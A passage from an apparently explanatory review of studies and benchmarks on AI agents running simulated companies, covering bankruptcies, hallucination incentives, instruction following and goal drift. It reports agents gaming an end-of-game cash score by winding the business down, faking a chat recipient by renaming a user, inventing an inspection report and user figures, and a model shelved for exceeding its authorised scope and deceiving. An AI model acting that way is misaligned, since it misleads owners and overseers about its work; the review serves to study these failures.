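| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 3 | $38,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
| GLM 5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 each | $0 |

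Only three models ended any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Altogether, 25 of the 48 runs went bankrupt.

A model could avoid bankruptcy while running the company badly. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 survived every run but lost most of the starting money even in their best ones. The three profitable models, however, went bankrupt in four of their nine runs.

The risk is clearest when failed runs count as zero. GPT-5.6 Sol's average then falls from $11.31 million to about $3.8 million. Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt once, so its average is between $4.2 million and $8.4 million, depending on how its other surviving run ended. Claude Opus 4.8's average is between $0.8 million and $1.6 million, so it is unclear whether it made money on average.

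It would be useful to add a manager that does nothing to the NovaMind simulation, like the control in CEO Arena. NovaMind has some fixed costs, so it would lose money under this manager, but it might well end with more than it did under the 13 models whose best runs ended below $1 million.

### How the agents ran the company

The agents' notes in their files differed considerably. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.7 narrowed its choices early and repeatedly decided in its notes to spend less, wait and protect cash. Because of the delays built into the simulation, that policy lets the product fall behind while the cash balance still looks safe.

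Claude Opus 4.8 tried many things at first but became more passive once it had built up some cash, and it had no customers left by around the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster, then wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. Claude Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept them, and it was still revising its plan in the last weeks. GPT-5.5 lost its lead most starkly. It held $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with $33,000.

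CEO-Bench scores only the cash a company has on the last day, so it doesn't count losing every customer as a failure. Money spent on keeping customers who will pay after day 500 is wasted. GPT-5.6 Sol finished close behind Claude Fable 5 despite having no customers for 80 days. Winding the company down may have been a sensible way to maximize the score, but it would have left a real owner with cash and no business.

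Claude Fable 5 still had a business at the end, though not a very profitable one. A planning program it wrote on day 469 lists 7,061 subscribers, who were due to pay about $1.18 million over the next billing cycle. Costs use up nearly all of that income in the program's central forecast. EnterpriseArena's score counted revenue as well as cash, which gives a surviving company some value. Adding a similar term to CEO-Bench's score would show whether the agents can distinguish an instruction to build a company from an instruction to collect cash.

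Chen and colleagues also looked for habits that separate good runs from bad ones. Claude Fable 5 directed 88% of its development money at particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. Targeting should help, because competitors copy broad improvements more easily than targeted ones. Fable and Opus 4.8 also forecast their cash more accurately during the first four weeks and put more advertising money into the channels that worked. The number of times the word "if" appears in an agent's notes was also measured, but it is much weaker evidence of planning. Most of these comparisons set two successful models against three that went bankrupt in every run, so any difference between strong and weak models would probably have looked like a habit of success.

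### How strong the fixed rule is

The simple rule that beat every agent follows a fixed plan and does not use customer complaints. Under it, the company sets its prices once and serves a single customer group. While cash stays above $100,000, the company spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for that group, $200 a day on general development and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It also buys enough computing capacity for recent demand and raises its support budget with the number of subscribers.

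If no customer paid, this spending alone would use up the first $900,000 in about four months. Following the rule means taking a loss that an agent protecting its cash would avoid, but the loss pays off. In Claude Fable 5's best run, cash similarly dropped to about $626,000 by day 30 before it began to grow.

The rule had two advantages, however, both described in the appendix. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of it on the same simulation that the agents faced and reported the best, whereas each agent had three attempts. The rule also places its advertising in the most effective channel for its customer group, which it looks up in the simulator's own table. The agents can't see that table and have to work out the best channel as part of their test.

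A constant policy can earn $15.76 million in this simulated market, but nobody has shown that a manager without inside knowledge would have found that policy. A fairer baseline would choose its advertising channels from sales data or at random. Chen and colleagues could also tune the baseline on one simulated market and then run it on several others. If it still beat the agents, that would suggest that following a good plan steadily works better than the agents' analysis and 500 days of adjustments.

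Chen and colleagues also estimate that a perfect manager could reach about $2.2 billion. They assume that the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups at the highest prices those customers would accept, then halve the result to allow for friction. They present the figure as a loose guide to the room for improvement, and it is weak evidence of what any manager could achieve in practice.

### One simulated market

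All 48 runs used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulator's chance events. The results therefore come from essentially one economy with one set of competitors, and another seed might favour different strategies.

GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.31 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The runs shared a seed, so external conditions were nearly the same and bad luck in the market is unlikely to explain the difference. The model's own choices must have varied greatly from run to run, which should worry an owner who can appoint it only once.

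Each model had only three runs, so Kimi K2.6 could easily have avoided bankruptcy by chance. A model that goes bankrupt in a third of its runs would survive all three about 30% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also shortened the job to 50 days, and no model ended above $1 million. They take this as a sign that agents are weak even at short-term goals. Another possible reason is that early spending in the game takes months to pay back. If so, the best strategy over 50 days might be to spend almost nothing and finish slightly below the starting balance. The fixed rule's result over the same 50 days would help show which explanation is right.

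### The same model in another harness

Chen and colleagues did most CEO-Bench runs in a minimal harness they wrote themselves, because two open-source harnesses had not handled memory reliably over 500 days. They then ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the coding products of the models' makers. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse.

The simulated company and the model were the same, so the harness made the difference. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was the products' built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering, but they couldn't fully inspect those instructions. Codex's loop, which suits tasks with a clear end, could also encourage an agent to do the minimum each week and hand back control.

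An owner is more likely to use a commercial product than a research harness, so the main results may overstate how well agents would perform in practice. But agents might do better with a harness designed for running companies than with the minimal one.

CEO-Bench's published results don't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or other models released since late July 2026. Success in one simulated business is a poor predictor of success in another, so Astra's average on Vending-Bench 2, which is 61% higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, doesn't show that it would beat the fixed rule on CEO-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 on Vending-Bench 2 but much better in its best run on CEO-Bench. Claude Fable 5, the best agent on CEO-Bench, ended its Vending-Bench 2 year with about $5,700, roughly half of what Opus 4.7 earned.

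### The other CEO-Bench

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with the same name as Princeton's, so this section calls it the reallocation test. It covers one kind of decision, moving money between a company's divisions, in 13 scenarios at seven invented companies. Five models, all small or fairly old, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, attempted each scenario once, producing 65 plans in total.

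In each scenario, the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing disagree about where the money should go. In a single pass, one model plays all four and then decides as chief executive. Fixed scoring rules check whether the plan is allowed, suits the company's situation and takes earlier decisions into account. The model doesn't have to carry out the plan, so the test measures only its judgement.

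Only five plans broke a hard constraint. The most common fault, in 21 of the 65 plans, was moving too little money. In one scenario, a division's market had shrunk by 35% after several rounds of extra funding, and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved just 3% of the budget. Some models instead adopted one adviser's view entirely. In another scenario, where the company was short of cash, the same model followed the marketing chief and moved 21% of the budget, although the technology chief had warned that the growing division could absorb only six percentage points.

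The caution resembles Claude Opus 4.7's habit of protecting cash, but Dai and colleagues themselves decided how bold the right plan should be, and no human executives tried the scenarios. They also report that models that weigh conflicting advice more deeply act less decisively, but the paper's average scores don't support this. The two models that scored highest for combining advice also scored highest for well-judged boldness.

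### Sound plans that agents didn't carry out

YC-Bench, by He and colleagues, gives more direct evidence of what happens between a decision and its execution. The agent spends a simulated year running a start-up that begins with eight employees and $200,000. It accepts client contracts, assigns staff to them and pays wages that rise with each completed contract. About a third of the clients offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work grows to at least three times the stated amount and the company will almost certainly miss the deadline. The agent can identify these clients only from its record of failures.

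The agent has access to the last 20 turns of its history and a notepad that appears in every prompt. The researchers tested 12 models, each under three random seeds. They conclude that only three models grew their capital, but in their results five made money on average, three of them consistently. Those three, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, each averaged more than $1 million. Of the 36 runs, 14 ended in bankruptcy.

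GPT-5.4 survived all three of its YC-Bench runs, although it had sat idle and gone bankrupt in EnterpriseArena. Differences between the two harnesses may explain much of the contrast. Each turn in YC-Bench opens with the company's funds, its payroll and an estimate of how long the money will last. The prompt also includes a five-step routine and an instruction to keep some work active at all times. EnterpriseArena left such choices to the agent. The jobs differ in other ways too, so this is only a likely explanation, but it fits what happened at Anthropic's shop, where set procedures helped more than a supervisor did.

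The models differed widely in note-taking, the habit that best predicted success. The three leading models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while most of the others wrote fewer than one. Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between note-taking and final funds was about 0.66. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main exception. It wrote 4.6 notes per 100 turns, more than GLM-5, but lost money on average and went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

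Sonnet wrote good notes but, in one run, did not follow them. On turn 7, it wrote down a correct test of whether the staff could finish a contract in time, and a rule to take one contract at a time. On turn 8, it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. It had an average of about seven contracts open at once over the whole run, and at one point 16.

Accepting several contracts at once was costly because employees divide their time between them. In an invented example that follows YC-Bench's rules, a contract needs 1,200 units of work and is due in eight days. A team that completes 300 units a day will finish it in four. If the team accepts four such contracts on the same day and divides its time equally, all of them will take 16 days and miss their deadlines. If it works on them one at a time, it will finish two on time.

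Forgetting can't explain why Sonnet broke its rule, because the harness showed the model its notepad on every turn. He et al. call this a gap between reasoning and execution. Another possible explanation, which they don't discuss, is that their prompt instructs the agent to "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible" and to start a second contract before moving time forward. Sonnet's rule of one contract at a time contradicted these instructions, so it could not follow both. The prompt doesn't explain the failure to check whether the contracts were feasible, though, since nothing in it prevented that. Removing the sentence about concurrent work and repeating the runs would show how much of the gap remains.

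The prompt explains less of Grok 4.20's failure. Grok correctly wrote in its notes that the money would last only another month. Yet with six days of funds left, it accepted work from a client whose contracts it had never completed successfully. It also went 81 days without finishing or cancelling one contract, until the company went bankrupt. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano issued fewer than one command per ten turns, and most of their turns contained only reasoning.

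Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about two notes per run but earned more than these models, which analyzed the task well but didn't follow their analysis. It repeated the same four commands every turn: accept a contract, assign all eight employees, start the work and move on. It took on 12 trap contracts and failed every one, but it never went bankrupt and averaged $394,000.

Giving the models more memory did not reliably improve their results. He et al. raised the number of visible turns from 20 to 30, 40 and 50 for four models. Three did best at 30 turns and GPT-5.4 did best at 20, and all four got worse beyond those points. With 30 turns instead of 20, GPT-5.4 issued fewer commands per turn and completed far less work.

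He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to failure to detect the trap clients, but no whole number out of 14 bankruptcies gives 47%. The figure probably refers to missed contracts, since their breakdown counts those. Even the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't avoid these clients completely. It usually identified them within about 25 turns and listed them in its notes as clients to refuse, but in August of one run it accepted a contract from one of them.

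## Laboratory experiments on each failure separately

When a simulated company goes bankrupt, the log usually contains several possible causes. Laboratory researchers change one thing at a time, such as the number of instructions in a prompt or the number of mistakes in an agent's history, and measure the effect. Their experiments give the best available explanations of why agents invent answers and drift from their goals. But the tasks are small and artificial, and many of the models are now more than a year old.

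### Why guessing pays

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Later training makes it more useful and truthful. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that fabrication begins in pretraining and persists through later training because of how the industry grades models. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

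Models learn patterns such as spelling well in pretraining, because correct spelling recurs in millions of documents. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern and may appear in only one obituary. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a freshly pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. A company's bank balance this Monday appears nowhere in the training data, so an agent that hasn't looked it up can only guess.

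Later training could teach the model to admit this, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 30% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero. Over ten such questions, the model that guesses scores about three points and produces about seven false statements. If each wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score for answering with confidence *p* becomes

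$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is positive only when *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of three points, the same guess is worth −1.8, and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Twig's token game for his virtual finance chief had this form, with a penalty one and a half times the reward.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing software. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they may unintentionally favor guessing.

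Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a simple check, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

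| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Claude Opus 4.5 also ranks last on accuracy, although it gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 or Grok 4.

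The researchers also told the models how they would be graded, including how much credit they would get for abstaining. On a scale where a wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Stating the credit for "I don't know" can therefore change what a model answers, which supports the suggestion that Twig should have given his agent an acceptable way to report finding nothing. The models were still not cautious enough when the penalty was larger. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

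### What the guessing theory leaves out

The experiment shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it doesn't show how much of today's fabrication comes from that reward. To measure that, Kalai and colleagues would have had to train two copies of one model, grade one on accuracy, penalise the other for errors, and compare what the two fabricated.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews one competing explanation, that the cause is a later stage of training, when developers reward the answers that human judges prefer. Judges tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained this way might invent whatever the person asking seems to want, even when it is not uncertain about the facts.

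This fits some of the workplace cases better. The vending agent that invented a safety inspection report for Andon Labs had just written in its reasoning that it had no such file, so it was not guessing. Twig's agent had likewise already calculated that its measure would raise costs. The theory of Kalai and colleagues applies to a finance agent that fills in a balance after the bank's system fails, but it does not easily apply to an agent that contradicts what it has just written.

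Agents can also change records to make something false look true. In TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm built in 2024 to test agents on office work, one agent had to ask a particular colleague a question on the company's chat system. It couldn't find that person, so it renamed another user to match. Anyone who read the chat later would have seen a message to the right name. Rewarding agents for finished tasks might encourage such shortcuts, but one episode isn't enough evidence to show that.

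### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A fabricated figure can do further damage once it is in the agent's history. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, its chance of a flawless record falls to one half after

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

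steps. At 99% accuracy that is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. An improvement too small to notice on a short test can therefore make a much longer job feasible.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant. To check this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first addition right, but even the best in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct through 15 turns less than half the time. The models' accuracy on single additions also fell as the conversation went on.

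The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Each version had the same number of turns, so any difference came from the errors, not the length. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history but still got worse as the errors increased. Pretraining teaches a model to continue the pattern of the text before it, so wrong sums in the history make another wrong sum more likely.

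Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better. When reasoning this way, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one without errors. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier totals. Most leading agents now run on reasoning models, so the simplest form of this effect may be largely out of date.

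That protection could fail in a job, because in the experiment all the numbers needed to recalculate the total were still in the prompt. An agent that reads last month's closing balance from its notes may have no way to recalculate it, and HurumoAI's memory documents contained invented biographies that had no original to check against. A reasoning model that treats a false note as evidence can reach a false conclusion even if it reasons carefully. Sinha and colleagues didn't test models on false notes that they couldn't check.

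Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing the earlier history reduced it. A harness designer who clears the history to remove mistakes may also remove the owner's orders.

### How many orders a model can follow

A model may not follow every instruction, even when all of them are in the prompt. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 models from seven companies between 10 and 500 instructions at once, each requiring the answer to include a particular word. The strongest models followed nearly all the instructions up to a certain number, beyond which their performance fell sharply. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68%.

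An owner who adds rules to a prompt one by one could miss this, because the first 50 may work perfectly without any warning that the model is close to its limit.

Shorter lists cause problems too, because an owner usually wants every order obeyed. If a model follows each of 12 orders 95% of the time, independently, it follows all 12 only 54% of the time. Twelve is a realistic number, since the average prompt in *AGENTIF* (2025), a test whose instructions resemble those given to agents, has 1,723 words and about 12 separate requirements. Models rarely met every requirement in its longest prompts.

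Success also depends on the type of instruction. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates on one instruction at a time. The model always obeyed a ban on commas, but it wrote the required number of sentences only 73% of the time, paragraphs 87% and bullet points 88%. If success on the three counts were independent, the model would get all three right in about 56% of answers.

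GPT-4o is an old model, but the difficulty hasn't disappeared. An August 2026 paper is titled *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*.

Still, the number of instructions explains few of the cases from shops and simulated companies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own rule of one contract at a time in YC-Bench, and Claudius went back to offering discount codes, but neither agent was struggling with hundreds of instructions. Sonnet's prompt recommended concurrent work, and Claudius's customers asked for discounts. The tests with required words lack this kind of conflict, because including one word seldom makes it harder to include another.

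### Orders that arrive one at a time

Executives seldom receive all their instructions in one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at the start. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, so the rewording involved in splitting the instructions was not the main cause.

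The models' best results declined only slightly, but their results became much less consistent. The models tended to fill gaps in an early message with assumptions, give a full answer too soon, and keep building on that answer after later messages contradicted it.

For example, an owner asks a finance agent on Monday to find a €300,000 loan. On Wednesday the owner adds that the company can't offer its software as security, and on Friday that repayments must not start before spring. By then the agent has compared lenders and drafted an application. It may now adjust the draft to fit the new conditions instead of restarting the search, as it should, and it can easily lose track of one of the conditions.

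Revealing an instruction one piece per turn is a harsher test than most real conversations, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore split 31 of the instructions into two to eight pieces and tested two models on them. Two pieces were enough to cause the problem. Their results suggest that an owner who has changed an assignment several times can take the simple precaution of restating the whole assignment in one message, preferably to an agent with a fresh history.

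Compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary, creates a different risk because the summary may omit an order entirely. Even if each weekly compaction kept a given order 98% of the time (an invented figure), the order would have only about a 35% chance of surviving a year. The real rate could be much better or worse, and none of the experiments above includes a compaction. Researchers could measure it by giving an agent an order, compacting its history several times, and then giving it an opportunity to break the order. Comparing it with an agent that kept its full history would show how many breaches were due to the summaries.

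### A release that OpenAI shelved

Newer and more capable models still exceed their instructions. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and the reported problems also included deception.

Delaying a flagship product is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that the maker considered the problem serious, but it does little to identify the cause. An agent can exceed its authority because the limit has dropped out of its context, because the limit is ambiguous, or because the goal of finishing the task influences its output more than the limit does. An owner could fix the first with a better harness and the second with a clearer prompt, but the third probably requires different training.

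### A fund manager that changes its goal

Drift is harder to study than a missed keyword, because a good manager also changes course when circumstances change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, dealt with this by using two goals that an agent could not pursue at once. The agent managed investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. Its prompt told it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock served only one goal.

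Every simulated quarter, the agent received prices and other news. Some messages pushed it towards the other goal, such as an email from an unhappy stakeholder or an article about a successful competitor, but none contained an order to change. The drift score measured the difference between the agent's investments with and without this pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score was 0.2.

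When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two stronger models, drifted most. Adding a few sentences to the prompt, including one that called profit the agent's "one and only goal", removed most of the drift.

Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable interpretation of a vague order. A human fund manager who ignored every email from stakeholders would probably lose the job too. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, for instance by describing how a change of strategy would help pension funds. Blunt demands for the change worked less well. Anthropic suspected that the same eagerness to help led Claudius to give discounts.

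In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end, then notice when it had reached a target and return to cutting emissions. The emphatic prompt was no longer enough to prevent drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, even after 64 quarters.

The agents were worse at selling old investments than at choosing new ones. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right stocks but kept many polluting ones, although its prompt told it to sell them. An owner who looked only at the latest purchases would think the agent had made the switch. Similarly, an agent in a company might apply a new credit policy to new customers but not to existing ones.

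### What causes the drift

Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted because the original goal was so far back in the text. They replaced the whole temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. The agents drifted much less, so distance alone was not the main cause.

They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its own replies and actions with random strings. Drift scores rose as the history contained more of these strings. The researchers take this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, but they call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant.

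The scoring is also a problem, because an agent that copies random strings can't call its trading tools and so gets the maximum drift score without favouring either goal. That result looks more like the collapsed runs in Vending-Bench, where agents kept repeating that the business was dead, than like a manager who gradually starts to care about profit. It supports the idea that agents copy their own history, but no working agent would produce the history used here.

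A more realistic experiment had one model continue from another's history. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued from a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks after taking over from GPT-4o mini, which it had never done when continuing its own work. Most of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable, but a later study repeated the idea with newer models.

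### Drift that passes to the next agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the profit version with the emphatic prompt on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. On its own, this result would suggest that drift disappears in better models.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini manage the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted from its goal, and had each newer model take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a long version with a temporary goal. Most of the others put new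 money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had done.

Ambiguous wording explains some of this. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt spelled out that the budget included investments the fund already held. With the vaguer wording, it could have read the order as applying only to new money.

This experiment matters for whole-role assignments because a company will replace the model behind its finance chief several times and will want to keep the records. Ratliff changed models but kept his agents' memory files, and Andon Labs moved Luna from one Claude model to another while it ran the shop. A new model that would have done the job well from a clean start could pick up its predecessor's habits from those records. However, the trading agents inherited a full conversation, and a summary or a file of notes might have a weaker effect.

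In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the agent's prompt from profit to emissions after 15 quarters, without sending a message about the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. With reasoning on, Sonnet usually adopted it, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An agent may therefore keep following its old role prompt if the owner edits it without saying so. Clearing the history or announcing the change would be a sensible precaution, though Menon and colleagues didn't compare these remedies.

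They also tested whether agents resist drift because they generally rank the standing prompt above later messages. Each agent had a standing order to seek profit and then received a direct request to cut emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the standing order every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it had inherited drift easily. Some models that had resisted inherited drift better usually obeyed the later request. An owner therefore can't assume that an agent that passes one test will pass the other.

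The researchers also tested the idea in a simulated emergency room, where the prompt told the agent to put insured patients first and the pressure came from patients dying. The effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting. A model that starts treating the sickest patients first has drifted by the study's definition, but many people would prefer it to one that kept putting insured patients first.

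### When agents work in teams

Cemri and colleagues (2025) read records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their later collection holds 1,642 records from seven frameworks, labelled by a language model. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in a smaller set of just over 200 records, about 42% of the failures came from how people had specified the system, 37% from problems between agents and 21% from poor checking of the result.

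*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a finer breakdown using the same types. Ignoring explicit task instructions accounts for 11.8%, wandering off the task for 7.4% and ending too early for 6.2%. Acting outside the assigned role accounts for only 1.5%, so these agents seem to have mostly kept to their roles even when they did the job badly.

Sorting failures doesn't identify their causes. The label "ended too early" fits an agent that wrongly believed it had finished, one that ran out of context and one whose harness cut it off. The records also come mostly from bounded tasks, so an early ending means an agent stopped before delivering something, not that an agent in an ongoing role, such as finance chief, stopped attending to the company.

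Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their comparison of agent teams to organisations of capable people that fail because of their structure. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an early version of the study they tried clearer role definitions and different ways of coordinating the agents, and that neither was sufficient. Their warning is fair for teams, but some single-agent failures have disappeared with a change of model. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested withstood the pressure that had swayed GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic no longer needed its fix for agents stopping early once it had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5.

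The types of failure also depend on how the team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different people and keep their information private. These agents can't lose a shared conversation because they don't have one, but they fail in new ways that require separate interests or private information. An AI chief executive negotiating with a supplier's agent would be in this position, so results from a cooperative team such as ChatDev's may be of little use in predicting how it would fail.

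### Whether the title itself matters

An agent with an executive title might behave differently from one with the same duties and no title. The closest controlled evidence concerns factual questions. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) put 162 roles into the prompts of several open models and asked them 2,410 questions. Adding a role did not improve accuracy over a prompt without one. Some roles helped with some questions, but methods for picking the best role in advance often did no better than chance.

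That is compatible with the drop in ChatDev's quality score when its developers removed the roles, because the role text also contained practical advice about the work. A company that wants better accounts should probably focus on describing the accounting procedures and treat "chief financial officer" as a label.

Neither experiment measured what an executive does over months, where a title could affect an agent's priorities more than its knowledge. In EnterpriseArena, GPT-5.4 repeatedly cited dilution as a concern, although dilution didn't affect the score. The title of finance chief may have prompted this, or the model might have done the same under any title. Running the same company with the prompt addressed in turn to a finance chief, a treasury clerk and an assistant without a title would show whether the title changes how often the agent raises money or passes.

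Giving an agent a job title in its prompt also gives it no power over other agents. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* notes that Kyle was HurumoAI's chief executive only in its written instructions. Nothing in the agents' set-up gave Kyle control over the others or made them follow it. The article contrasts this with a virtual laboratory built by James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, in which a professor agent actually coordinated a team of student agents while another agent looked for mistakes. The team designed new proteins to target mutated versions of the Covid virus, and two of the proteins showed promise in simple laboratory tests.

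Real authority isn't enough to ensure that an AI executive controls its staff. Seymour Cash could set targets and refuse requests at Anthropic's shop, and it still approved too much. But an owner who reads that an "AI chief executive" failed to control its staff should first check whether the harness let it control anyone.

### From the experiments to a whole job

The effect of a bad history has the firmest experimental support. Sinha and colleagues changed only the earlier answers, and Menon and colleagues gave the same newer models a history from a weaker agent. Many models did worse in both studies. Similar copying therefore probably prolonged the collapses in Vending-Bench, though this remains an inference.

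There is no comparable experiment on stoppage. An agent that has passed for 20 months might pass again because its history is full of passes, which would fit the copying explanation. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-5.4's disengagement as well, because the harness erased the conversation every month and only short notes could carry the habit forward. The model might instead treat each monthly prompt as a small task and end it as soon as it has an acceptable answer. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving one model the same company in the same month, with notes that record either 20 passes or 20 funding requests, and counting how often it acts. They could then keep the notes fixed and change the prompt to require a balance check before the agent may pass.

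One failure can also cause another, which tests of each failure separately will miss. Suppose the bank's system is down and a finance agent guesses the balance. The agent records the guess in its notes, and the next week's session treats it as a fact. A forecast based on it shows plenty of cash, so the agent stops following its instruction to keep six months of costs in reserve, then takes no further action for the rest of the quarter. Kalai and colleagues' experiment covers the first of these steps, but measuring how often a wrong answer to a factual question leads to a missed payroll requires following agents through the whole sequence.

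The experiments are also short compared with an executive's tenure. The longest trading runs in the study by Arike and colleagues covered 74 simulated quarters but only somewhat over 100,000 tokens of text. An agent using 2,000 tokens a day would reach 100,000 in about seven weeks.

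## How a job title changes the way people check an AI's work

A fabricated report does harm only if nobody catches it, so the damage depends partly on its reader. Ratliff caught the invented report of 200 users at HurumoAI. Giving an agent a name, a job title and a place on the organisation chart may change how carefully managers read its work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a survey and a randomised experiment in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Wiles is a professor at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at the research institute of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy.

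### Agents on the organisation chart

The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, all in the private sector and most in the United States. Of these, 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. A senior executive at a logistics company described one such agent as having a job description, a clear role and performance targets.

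Both figures are probably too high for companies in general. The managers came from a commercial network of experts, and about nine in ten of those in the experiment were excited about AI. Wiles and colleagues cite two 2025 surveys in which 23% to 35% of organisations had adopted agents. If 23% of companies list agents on their charts, at least about two-thirds of adopters would have to do so, which is hard to believe.

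Part of the gap may come from counting managers instead of companies, because large firms employ many managers and list agents more often. The question was also broad enough to count a box marked "AI agent" in a diagram of how invoices move through a department, even if nobody there thought of the agent as staff.

### The same drafts under three labels

About a week after the survey, in January 2026, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budget documents.

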